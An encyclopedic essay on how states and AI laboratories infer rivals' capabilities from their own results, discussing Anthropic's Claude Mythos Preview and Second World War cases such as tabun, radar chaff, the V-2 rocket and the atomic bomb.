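# Inferring rivals' AI capabilities from one's own results

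## The inference and what it assumes

States with weapons programmes and companies that train AI models often have to guess what their rivals can do, because the rivals keep their best work secret. They often infer this from their own results. A laboratory that has just made something work concludes that other laboratories of about the same strength have made it work too, or soon will.

In a recent example, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. In *Project Glasswing*, which announced a scheme to put the model to work for defenders, Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Commentators asked who else had such a model or would have one next. Writers at Just Security, a website on law and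 national security, thought OpenAI and Google "likely to develop similar capabilities". They added that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

To support the inference, Anthropic cited the general rate of AI progress, and Just Security cited, in part, the record of earlier models. Neither amounts to knowledge of a particular model inside another company, so the inference also depends on premises about the rival.

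### The premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. We can do it.
2. The rival has similar people, computing power and knowledge.
3. The rival has tried to do it.
4. The rival has had enough time.
5. So the rival can do it.

In conversation, people tend to state only the first and last lines of this argument. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because one of two equally good teams can fail where the other succeeds. But an unexamined false premise is the larger danger. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director of intelligence, described this pattern in his foreword to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles Heuer wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. MacEachin recalled logically valid forecasts that almost everyone agreed on and that turned out "dead wrong" because one plausible premise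 was false. Often the analysts had based that premise on their own picture of the world, without evidence.

Even when the speaker has the result in hand, the premise "We can do it" is ambiguous, because "it" doesn't specify how reliably or at what cost. One model might find a deep software flaw after a thousand false alarms and at great expense, while another finds such flaws every day for a few dollars. Both can find software flaws, and a rival might have the unreliable model and be years away from the reliable one. The inference should therefore be about comparable capability, which is the ability to achieve the same result at similar reliability and cost, whatever the method.

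Outsiders could not fully make that comparison for Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the model had found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone undetected for 27 years, which is impressive but is a single find. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate for any of its cybersecurity benchmarks. Without one, it is hard to say what a rival would have to match. She also noted, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, that the company had not compared the model with traditional static analysis tools, which scan code for faults without running it. That comparison matters because a rival could have comparable capability through a different method. If a good engineer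 with an ordinary scanner could find the same flaws at the same cost, many rivals had the capability before Anthropic trained the model.

Developing an AI capability shows that it is possible, for a rival as well as for oneself. A single success is much weaker evidence of how hard the capability is to develop, because the task could have been easy or the attempt could have been lucky.

An outsider can partly check the premise about similar resources by counting a rival's researchers and estimating its stock of chips. Knowledge is harder to assess. General similarity is enough if the result came from skill that every strong laboratory has, but if it depended on one technique, the rival needs that technique or a substitute, and a head-count won't show whether it has either. Even the developer may not know which of its own choices produced the result.

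Inferring a rival's capability from one's own result assumes that the rival has tried to get the same result, and this is the premise people most easily leave unstated. If a result needs a dedicated effort, as a new weapon does, a rival that never made the effort does not have it, however able its scientists are. With AI, a rival may meet the premise without intending to. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and tied its skill at attacks to its skill at coding. If the ability to break software comes with the ability to write it, any rival that has trained a strong enough coding model has in effect tried, whether or not anyone there cared about attacks. It might even have the capability without knowing, because it never tested for it. Anthropic leaned this way when it wrote that "AI models have reached a level of coding capability" at which they surpass nearly all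 humans at breaking software. That claim is about more than one model, but the evidence was a single model of Anthropic's. Extending the result to other models is reasonable if the skill depends on general coding ability, and much less so if it came from something peculiar to Anthropic's training.

The time a rival has had to develop a capability runs from when it began work, which one seldom knows. Public dates are a poor substitute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical description that accompanied the model, is dated 7 April. But the press had learned of the model in March through a data leak, and the public could first use a model of the same class on 9 June, as Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports. Anyone who dated the capability by public release would have been more than two months late. The hold-back time is how long a developer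 has a model working internally before releasing or announcing it. Rivals have hold-back times too, so a rival's silence is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Already, soon, or if it tried

"The rival can do it" can mean that the rival already has the capability, that it will soon have it, or that it could have it if it tried. People often treat these as the same claim, but each depends on different premises, and different evidence would refute each.

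The weakest claim is that a rival could have the capability if it tried. This assumes that the capability is possible and that the rival has the means to develop it, but nothing about what the rival wants. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute, because if the rival never tries, there are no failed attempts to count as evidence against it.

Saying that the rival already has the capability means asserting that every premise is true today. That claim is at least definite. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a manual for American military intelligence analysts, separates questions of fact, which have a single correct answer, from questions of judgment, which make up most of an analyst's work. The manual counts some scientific and technical questions as questions of fact, though their answers often depend on very precise details. Whether a rival has a model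 that finds a given kind of flaw with a given reliability is such a question, and someone at the rival could look up the answer or at least run the test.

The prediction that a rival will soon have the capability adds a forecast about pace, which can't be proved wrong unless it includes a date. The prediction could also come true without similar people or computing power, because the rival may copy, buy or steal the capability. Distillation is one route. Just Security mentioned another, reporting that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Someone with stolen access can use the model while the access lasts but may be unable to build another. Such episodes are good reasons to expect a capability to spread, but they are not evidence that anyone else had reached it independently. Announcing the capability may also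 change the forecast, because a rival that had not thought it possible now knows that it is.

People can easily argue that a rival could build a capability if it tried, then speak as though they had shown that the rival already has it. The wording of the question can hide this mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency manual gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question, because trying to answer it means accepting that the weapons exist. "Who else has one?" has the same fault. A better question would be whether any other developer now has a model that does this particular thing this reliably.

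### Mirror imaging

Intelligence analysts call a closely related mistake mirror imaging, the assumption that others think, choose and act as one would oneself. Heuer describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An American analyst who does not know what another government will do supposes that it will do what the United States would do in the same circumstances. Heuer advises analysts to be suspicious of any thought that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1998, shortly before his book came out, India surprised American intelligence by testing nuclear weapons, although there had been reports of preparations. Analysts had assumed that fear of American economic sanctions would deter the new Indian government. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

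Nobody in that episode had doubted that India could set off a nuclear device, since it had done so in 1974. The mistake was about what India would choose to do, and the classic warning is also about choices. Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, begins with the point that an actor must form an image of others and their intentions to predict what they will do, and that this image may be wrong. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US military study of competition with China, still treats mirror imaging as a danger in understanding how each side judges and decides. Capabilities are a separate unknown. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, an introduction to analytic methods, notes that an adversary may conceal its intentions, its capabilities, or both.

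So inferring a rival's capabilities from one's own results is not necessarily mirror imaging. An engineer who says that radio waves behave the same way on both sides of a border assumes nothing about how anyone thinks. The risk of mirror imaging comes from the premise that the rival has tried to develop the same capability. To have tried, the rival must have thought of it, believed it possible, wanted it, and chosen to spend money on it rather than on something else. Someone who has just done all this finds it natural, and may forget that another organisation could have stopped at any of these steps.

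Heuer describes a case in which a guess about motive distorted an estimate of capability. In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss it because "there is no enemy they could effectively use it on". In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Here the analysts' mirror imaging about what South Africa ought to want led them to underestimate what it could do. Inference from one's own results usually leads to an overestimate instead, because the reasoner wanted the capability and assumes the rival did too.

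Heuer warns against mirror imaging because people in other cultures do not think as Americans do. That reason has less force for two AI companies in the same city that hire from the same pool and sell to the same customers. He also concedes that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing but mirror imaging to go on, though he advises against placing much confidence in the result. Estimating others from oneself, which psychologists call social projection and have studied in experiments, is not always a bad habit.

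Heuer also offers a test that suits the premise that the rival tried. An analyst imagines learning from an infallible source that the rival never tried, then looks for a believable reason. The rival's experts may have declared the capability impossible, or it may already have had another way to the same end. It may also have feared that using the capability would teach its enemies to copy it. If reasons like these come easily, the premise needs evidence of its own.

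### The reverse inference

In the reverse inference, a group that lacks a capability, or has failed to build it, concludes that its rival lacks it too. In the stronger form, the group has tried hard and failed, and it reasons that the rival is no better and so has also failed. In the weaker form, the group has not tried, usually because the capability seemed useless or impossible, and it assumes that the rival took the same view. The weaker form is mirror imaging again, because it depends on the rival having made the same choice.

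Inferring from a success is more secure than inferring from a failure, because a success proves that the thing can be done, while a failure proves only that one team, with the methods it tried, did not manage it by a certain date. A rival with a different method might still succeed. But when a strong team makes a long and serious attempt and fails, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. How much weight it deserves depends on how many separate approaches the team tried and how likely the rival is to have thought of another.

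### Belief and planning assumptions

Suppose a company that runs hospital software hears about Claude Mythos Preview. Its security staff may think it unlikely that any criminal group has an equivalent, but still decide to repair their systems as though one did, because the repairs would cost far less than a successful attack. They are using a planning assumption, which people act on as if it were true because being wrong could do serious harm, whether or not they think it likely. A five per cent chance that a rival has the capability can justify a planning assumption, but not a belief that the rival has it.

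The difference is easy to lose in practice. An official writes "assume the enemy has it" in a plan, colleagues copy the line into other documents, and after a year it reads like a finding. The Defense Intelligence Agency manual recommends periodic reviews of the information behind an assessment, partly to keep assumptions and weak judgments "from becoming fact over time". Historians face a similar problem when they infer beliefs from precautions. A general's order for gas masks is, alone, poor evidence that he believed the enemy had gas, since he may have only thought it possible. In one announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would spread and started a defensive programme that would have made sense even if the company had thought the spread merely possible.

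### Judging a case

To judge a past use of the inference, we need to know what someone concluded about the rival and on what grounds, what the rival actually had at the time, and how the truth came out. The date matters. For example, De Klerk's disclosure shows that South Africa eventually had nuclear weapons, but it does not by itself establish what the country could have tested in 1977.

The grounds for the inference matter because its conclusion can be right by accident. Heuer observes that analysts get little systematic feedback on their judgments, and that even when an event they foresaw happens, they typically cannot be sure it happened for the reasons they expected. If a rival turns out to have had the capability, that supports the inference only to the extent that the rival developed it as the inference assumes, through its own attempt, with similar means and enough time. If the rival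 stole the design, the conclusion is still true, but the reasoning behind it gains no support.

How evidence about a rival emerges affects whether one can conclude that it lacked a capability. A rival can prove that it had a capability by demonstrating it or disclosing a single file, but to prove that it had none, it would have to disclose all its files. A public release is also limited evidence, because it shows that a developer had a capability by that date but not how much earlier the developer might have had it.

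Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five surprise attacks that intelligence services had failed to foresee. In all five, when specific reports of preparations contradicted a broad assumption about the enemy, the services kept the assumption. That is a good reason to give direct evidence about a rival more weight than an argument from one's own position. But Ben-Zvi picked only failures, so his result cannot show how often services keep the broad assumption and are right. Stories about misjudged rivals have the same weakness, because surprises get into the history books while hardly anyone records the times a laboratory correctly assumed its rival was level with it.

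## Nerve gas, radar chaff and the V-2 rocket in the Second World War

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the Allies could read German documents and question German scientists, so historians can check what each side believed about the other's weapons. Britain's leaders guessed correctly that Germany had also discovered how to blind radar with chaff. Germany's leading poison-gas chemist told Hitler, incorrectly, that other countries knew about Germany's nerve gas. British rocket experts based their estimate of the V-2's weight on the only kind of rocket they knew how to build, and the estimate was six times too high.

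### Tabun

Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and the German chemical company IG Farben developed it in secret. Tabun disables the enzyme that clears away acetylcholine, the chemical nerves use to make muscles contract. The muscles then stay contracted, and the victim stops breathing. Germany stockpiled more than 12,000 tons of tabun, according to the encyclopedia article *Tabun (nerve agent)*, but never used it in battle. The Nazis forced prisoners at the Dyhernfurth concentration camp to make it and often denied them treatment after lethal exposures, according to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*.

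On 15 May 1943 Otto Ambros, IG Farben's chief chemist, attended a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia that ended with an hour on poison gas. He described it after the war as a defendant at Nuremberg, in testimony that the Nuernberg Military Tribunal published. Ambros showed Hitler a table of the General Staff's requirements, factory output and stocks. For most gases, supply was less than half the requirement. Hitler asked what the other side was doing, and Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany could. Hitler accepted that, but said of the nerve gas tabun, "In this we have a monopoly in Germany."

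Ambros told Hitler that other countries probably knew of tabun too. He said that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that sarin, a related nerve agent, was in the patent literature. He added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would "very shortly" copy them and make far more. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was also present. His memoirs, as HistoryNet summarises them, include both the warning about mustard gas and Hitler bringing up tabun.

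Ambros had claimed that other countries already knew of tabun and could soon make it if they had to. The second claim is plausible, because the Allies would have had battlefield samples and a large chemical industry to work with. The first was false, and his evidence for it was weak even given what he knew then. A published description of a compound need not mention that tiny doses of it kill. If tabun really had been in print since 1902, chemists everywhere, including those in Germany, had overlooked it as a weapon for 34 years.

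The Allies had at least heard rumours of German nerve gas, although Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) says they "had no knowledge" of the German agents. In June 1942 a US War Department bulletin, Tactical and Technical Trends' *Nerve Gas* (1942), passed on unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "nerve gas" in Russia. The reports were apparently false. The army's Chemical Warfare Service commented in the bulletin that American chemists knew of no such agent that was practicable to make. An officer who read this would probably have concluded that Germany had no such gas either, which is the reverse of the German chemist's inference that the Americans knew what he knew.

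The International Churchill Society (2022) suggests another reason Ambros was so sure. American scientific journals had stopped publishing discoveries in this field, and he may have wrongly taken this as a sign that the United States was hiding a weapon. American military censors were blocking publications, but the United States had no nerve gas to hide. This explanation remains tentative because, in his testimony about the meeting, Ambros mentioned old publications and patents but not missing ones.

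A lack of journal papers on a subject is evidence of a secret weapon only to the extent that papers would have kept appearing without one. In wartime, censors hold back papers for many reasons and scientists leave their usual research, so gaps appear with or without a weapon. A gap can still be a sign of a real weapons program, as when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers about uranium had disappeared from Western journals. But a German who took the old papers as proof that the Americans knew about the weapon, and the later lack of papers as proof that they were hiding it, had no observation left that could count as evidence against the idea.

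How far the belief held Germany back is uncertain. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in the control of chemical weapons, called the German restraint "a real mystery", as Hot Air reports. There are good explanations that don't involve tabun. David Moore, a toxicologist and former US Army official, thinks that Hitler expected retaliation, "if not in kind". That expectation would have been correct, since Churchill told his Chiefs of Staff in February 1943 that Britain would drench German cities with gas if Germany used it on the Russians, according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*. Mustard gas would have been enough for that. Ambros also testified to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Hitler did not want to use gas, though Ley, Goebbels and Bormann did. Ambros said that he and Speer resisted when its supporters tried again in August 1944.

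Ambros gave that account while on trial, when he had every reason to present himself as having prevented a gas war. Frank Dinan, a chemist at Canisius College, gives him more credit, arguing that he exaggerated what the Allies could do, according to History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas*. If Ambros did this deliberately, the meeting is an example of an expert influencing a dictator, and is little evidence of how experts infer a rival's capabilities. The case for using gas was already weak, and his advice seems to have removed one argument for it, that nobody could retaliate in kind.

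### Window and Düppel

Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. A strip of foil half a wavelength long returns a very strong echo for its size, so a few pounds of strips thrown from an aircraft can look like a bomber on the screen. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns, used a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so the right length for the strips was about 27 centimetres. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel, and the general name today is chaff.

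The idea of radar chaff reached a British government committee in 1937. Churchill credits it to Frederick Lindemann, his scientific adviser and later Lord Cherwell, in a 1950 newspaper instalment of *The Hinge of Fate*. Aetherczar (2011), a blog, credits R. V. Jones, the physicist who went on to run scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry. Experts had doubts, and nobody tested the strips until early 1942, when the trials succeeded.

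Bomber crews wanted Window at once, but Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret until Britain had a countermeasure. Anyone who found the strips could copy them and use them against British radar, which was as vulnerable as German radar. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, recalled in his 1947 memoir that the main objection was always fear of what the strips would do to Britain's own defences (excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*).

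The Germans had been through much the same reasoning. *Düppel considerations* summarises a wartime German timetable from the papers of Fritz Trenkle, a historian of German radar. According to the timetable, an engineer named Hoffmann-Heyden pointed out on 22 August 1941 that foil could jam radar, though the year may be a typing error. A conference of professors discussed the threat on 19 January 1942. The air ministry called for immediate action against it on 29 October, and the test establishment at Werneuchen reported on this kind of jamming on 6 January 1943. So German experts were worrying about Düppel at about the time the British first tried out Window. Churchill learned after the war that Göring had seen the danger, impounded the papers and forbidden anyone to mention the subject, but the timetable suggests that some people went on working on it.

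For a long time, each side had radar-jamming foil and held it back. According to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, neither was sure that the other knew of it. Both might have been more certain if they had reasoned from their own results. Foil strips need no rare materials or large factory, and any country with good radar engineers has people likely to think of them. Inference from one's own results is strongest for ideas that are this easy to think of and carry out.

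In December 1942 the British intercepted a message showing that the Germans knew of Window and were afraid to use it. In *Scientific Intelligence*, a lecture on his wartime work, Jones (1947) argued that the British therefore no longer needed to fear teaching the Germans anything by using it. Yet he and others had to press for its use for at least six more months. Churchill wrote in 1950 that when he met the heads of Bomber and Fighter Command on 22 June 1943, "we guessed that the Germans must have thought of" it. It is unclear why he called this a guess, half a year after the intercept. He may have forgotten the message, or he may have preferred not to mention intercepted signals. If he was hiding a source, his account makes the decision look more dependent on inference than it was.

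Besides relying on the guess, Churchill and his commanders reckoned at the meeting that Britain would gain more than it lost even if Germany adopted the strips, because Germany's bomber force was shrinking while the British attack was growing. Their experts expected British bomber losses to fall by more than a third. They held off a little longer to protect operations in Sicily, and the RAF first dropped Window over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, about a year and a half after the trials and seven months after the intercept. For some months, bomber losses fell to about half their previous level.

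The Germans used foil against Britain on the night of 7 October, eleven weeks after Hamburg, and in a heavy raid in January 1944 it seriously affected British radar. Jones was right that a German who already knew of the device had nothing to learn from seeing it. But the Germans had held back partly because they expected to lose more than they gained if both sides used it, and Britain removed that reason by using it first. Fighter Command was therefore reasonable to worry about its own radar, though not about giving away the secret. Britain's choice was a good one because the German bomber force was weak, which no reasoning about who had thought of foil could have revealed.

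Germany knew about chaff but was not ready for it. German engineers had orders to find countermeasures from late 1942, but according to the timetable they demonstrated one, an improved radar called Würzlaus, on 10 August 1943. By then Hamburg had burned, and British listeners had heard German ground controllers and fighter pilots quarrelling in confusion over the radio.

### The V-2

The German army took up long-range rockets around 1930, partly because the Treaty of Versailles had left it short of artillery. Britain had no such reason and paid little attention to liquid-fuel rockets. Even the German army nearly gave up on them. In January 1932 Karl Becker, who headed its ballistics section, reported that black powder was the only practical propellant. Walter Dornberger, a younger officer, persuaded him to let the work on liquid fuels continue. This history comes from *The Threat From Long-Range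 Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history. On 3 October 1942 the A-4, a rocket that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen and was later called the V-2, climbed more than fifty miles and flew about 120.

In November 1939 an anonymous letter-writer sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report that mentioned rockets and the experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic. The British learned almost nothing more until December 1942, when an agent reported trials of a long-range rocket. In April 1943 the Chiefs of Staff had Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, put in charge of an investigation. The official history and Jones's 1956 article *The Scientific Intelligencer* give enough figures to compare the British estimates with the real weapon.

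| Date | Estimate | Length | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | War Office paper | 95 feet | about 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| May 1943 | Sandys's first report | 20 feet | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| June 1943 | Sandys's third report | about 38 feet | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| Summer 1944 | Jones's section | about 45 feet | 12 tons | 1 ton |
| | The V-2 as built | 46 feet | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

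In June 1943 reconnaissance aircraft photographed large rockets at Peenemünde. The photographs gave the experts real dimensions, but their estimates got worse before they got better because they assumed the wrong fuel. The only practicable rockets they knew burned cordite, a solid explosive, in a steel case. Cordite burns inside its container, so the whole case has to withstand the pressure of the gas, and British engineers could do no better than equal weights of cordite and steel. A rocket of the size photographed would weigh about 80 tons if built this way. With so heavy a case, it would be pointless unless it carried a warhead of about ten tons, so the experts supposed that it did.

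A liquid-fuel rocket can fly much farther than a cordite one because a pump can feed fuel from light tanks into a small combustion chamber, and only the chamber has to withstand the full pressure. The V-2 weighed nearly thirteen tons at launch and burned about nine. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting weight divided by its empty weight. A cordite rocket that is half propellant, without a warhead, has a weight ratio of 2 and a logarithm of 0.69. The V-2 has a ratio of 13 to 4 and a logarithm of 1.18. At equal exhaust speed, the V-2 therefore goes 1.7 times as fast and, since range grows roughly with the square of speed, nearly three times as far.

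Liquid-fuelled rockets were not a secret. Hermann Oberth had published a treatise in Germany in 1923 that emphasised liquid fuels, and the American Robert Goddard had launched a rocket with petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926. A prisoner of war had even told the British that the V-2's propellant was alcohol, but they had no particular reason to believe him over other informants, and the experts relied on what they knew from their own work.

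The estimate of 60 to 100 tons went before the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943. Cherwell thought the rocket story was a hoax to hide a real weapon, possibly a flying bomb. He doubted that the Germans would spend effort on something so unwieldy, and he found it suspicious that they had left rockets uncamouflaged at Peenemünde. His doubts rested partly on a reverse inference, since the rocket seemed to exceed what was then thought possible, and partly on mirror imaging about what a sensible German would choose to build.

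Sandys replied that a hoax would be absurd, because it would most likely provoke a heavy British raid on a valuable station. Jones agreed, and said that the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his case for the German bombing beams had been in 1940, when he had been right against expert opinion. He also had good evidence against a hoax, from a circular that no deceiver would have expected to reach London. A clerk in the German air ministry had sent it to experimental stations to tell them about petrol coupons. It listed the stations, apparently in order of importance, and put Peenemünde above several that the British already knew to be serious.

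The committee did not settle the argument but decided to bomb Peenemünde anyway. Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* recounts that eight days later Dornberger and his engineer Wernher von Braun enthralled Hitler with a film of the successful launch. The bombers attacked on 17 August. British planners meanwhile prepared for a weapon far worse than the real one. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people, and that one landing in London every hour for a month might in theory kill 108,000.

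Expert opinion shifted in the autumn because of an Allied success. Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel engineer, visited the United States and saw experiments with liquid fuels and with pumps to feed them. Within a few days of returning to Britain, he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of the size photographed at Peenemünde. Ten of a committee of eleven scientists and technicians then agreed that such a rocket could carry between one and five tons for 200 miles. The exception was Alwyn Crow, who directed Britain's own rocket development. None of Lubbock's information came from Germany, yet it seems to have persuaded the experts more than months of reports about the enemy had, because it showed them that people on their own side could design such a rocket.

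The scientists still didn't know what the Germans had built. At a meeting in early November they concluded that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons with a ten-ton warhead was possible. No such rocket existed, and they had earlier doubted the one that did. In late October Cherwell was still saying that the rocket would prove to be "a mare's nest", but he still had a sixty-ton rocket in mind. Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, notes that the dispute had centred on the weight of the warhead. On that point Cherwell's scepticism was better founded than his reputation suggests, though he was wrong to conclude that there was no rocket.

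A stray trial rocket that fell in Sweden in June 1944 let British intelligence settle how heavy the V-2 was. British officers who examined the fragments found that a pump had fed two liquids into the combustion chamber and that one of the liquids seemed to have lubricated its own pump. This reminded Jones's section of a textbook process for liquefying gases, and they concluded that the liquid was oxygen. They had hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners, many of them bogus, so they kept only the five that mentioned liquid oxygen. All five described a light rocket. Jones told the War Cabinet to expect a twelve-ton rocket with a one-ton warhead, while the experts still said that such a low weight was impossible. The first V-2s hit Britain that September.

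### Jones on one's own side's results

Jones thought British experts were often better than their German counterparts, yet they were repeatedly wrong about new German weapons. He did not blame incompetence. The laws of nature are the same in every country, so an expert can report what they permit, like a spy on nature. But he can be mistaken, as other spies can, and he has no special knowledge of how the enemy has chosen to do a job.

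In 1942, aerial photographs showed two large radar dishes at each German night-fighter station, one of them always ringed by searchlights. Jones's section concluded that one dish followed the bomber and the other guided the fighter. British radar experts objected that the second dish must be a spare, as it would be in Britain, and that they could not combine two sets accurately enough for an interception. But the Germans routinely built all their radar to a higher accuracy, and they were using the dishes as Jones's section had concluded.

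Jones attributed the experts' confidence to what he called "principles of impotence". Physics has made great advances by accepting that certain things can't be done, such as sending a signal faster than light. A scientist whose experiment fails is therefore tempted to decide that he has found another such law, and he then discourages his countrymen from trying again. British service laboratories had tested lead sulphide and other materials for eighteen years without finding an infra-red detector that worked much beyond 1.8 microns. In 1944 Jones's section proved that the Germans had lead sulphide cells that reached 3.5 microns. The Germans made the same kind of mistake about radar at centimetre wavelengths, which many physicists had thought radio valves could not produce. The Germans were astonished to recover a working set from a British aircraft.

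A side's own failure is therefore much weaker evidence about a rival than the people who failed will think, and never having tried is no better evidence. In his memoir *Most Secret War*, which Aetherczar quotes at length, Jones wrote that experts may lack a weapon because they never thought of it or, more likely, because they thought of it and did careless work. He thought the most dangerous case was when the enemy had succeeded and one's own experts had not, because intelligence officers then had to overcome disbelief at home with no expert help.

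Experts are useful again when their own side has succeeded, because they know what to look for. Jones called it normal for both sides to have a new weapon. Britain and Germany developed the hollow charge, an explosive shaped to pierce armour, almost simultaneously and in great secrecy, and radar and the jet engine were other examples. But he also listed blind spots, such as the lack of bulletproof petrol tanks in Britain's pre-war aircraft, and he didn't count either kind of case, so "normal" is an impression. He thought that to show the enemy lacks a weapon one's own side has, intelligence must search every place where the enemy might be developing it. Ambros could not have done that for tabun, and nothing he told the court suggests that anyone had tried.

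Jones was not a neutral judge of this, since most of his stories end with him right and the experts wrong. He conceded that the experts alone had sometimes been right, but described no such case. He did describe a mistake of his own. His section concluded that hydrogen peroxide and permanganate powered the flying bomb, because a fuel store was divided by a blast wall and soldiers were trained to handle the two chemicals. The section was pleased to have found fuels that Britain had never used. In fact, the chemicals drove only the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived at the site already full of ordinary fuel. Evidence from the enemy's side can therefore mislead too, although this error did not change what the British did.

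Jones also thought that one side's success helps its rival. Most people doubt that a radically new weapon can work, and even its champions hesitate to ask for money. Once somebody has shown that it works, those doubts disappear, and engineers who get a bad result know to blame the experiment rather than the idea. He therefore judged that the explosion at Hiroshima helped the Soviet Union about as much as anything a spy could have told it.

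## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

In 1938 Otto Hahn and his colleagues in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two. This releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei, so physicists in several countries soon wondered whether a bomb was possible. The explosive has to be uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which forms from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor. By 1942 American and German physicists understood both routes to a bomb, but neither country yet had the factories needed for either.

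### Fear of a German lead

According to the Nuclear Museum, the refugee physicists Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè were extremely worried about a German bomb. Germans had split uranium first, and Germany still had the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. American fears peaked in the middle of 1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans planned to have any. Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work, and his memo asked for more. His argument also served his wish to speed up the American project.

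Compton was right about what the Germans knew. Bernstein and Cassidy note in *Bomb Apologetics* that Weizsäcker told the German army in 1940 that a reactor could make bomb material, and that another physicist, Fritz Houtermans, proposed plutonium in August 1941. But in the month of Compton's memo, German researchers told Albert Speer that with the resources at hand they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Germany gave up on the weapon but kept a small reactor project. The Americans considered much the same physics that summer and decided to build factories.

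By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because its officers could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no construction on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had come to plan on the assumption of a German bomb and would not accept this conclusion as final. In January 1944 he wrote that he first needed to explain the Germans' early interest and the repeated reports that they had enough raw material.

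Groves could also have used his own results to argue against a German bomb. By 1944 he knew that a bomb took enormous plants and tens of thousands of workers, and Germany would have struggled to build such plants unseen under Allied bombing. But this argument depends on the rival using a similar method. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the Americans designed their bombs, still acknowledged that the Germans might find a way to enrich uranium, and a method that took few enough resources would not have needed a conspicuous factory.

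Groves sent a scientific intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its scientific leader, physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. The captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg (HistoryNet). He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the mission had seized the remaining laboratories, materials and scientists. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but Goudsmit's findings and Heisenberg's own statements in the summer of 1945 contradict this.

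### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946, the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government kept the transcripts secret for nearly fifty years, according to The New York Review of Books. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that the original German text of the transcripts has apparently disappeared and that the scientists may have known about the microphones.

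On 6 August a British officer told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When they said no, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed his own side with a device that did not work. Hahn, who had thought a bomb was twenty years away, was ready to bet that it was a bluff. They believed the news only after they heard the official announcement at nine o'clock.

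Heisenberg came close to stating this reverse inference outright. He said an invention should surprise only people who have had nothing to do with it, and "it's a bit odd after we have been working on it for five years." But the Germans' failure was poor evidence that a bomb was hard to build, because they had hardly tried. Karl Wirtz, who worked on separating uranium-235, said that they had put one man on one promising method and that the Americans might have had ten thousand. Later that evening Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, because he had never believed anyone could get it pure.

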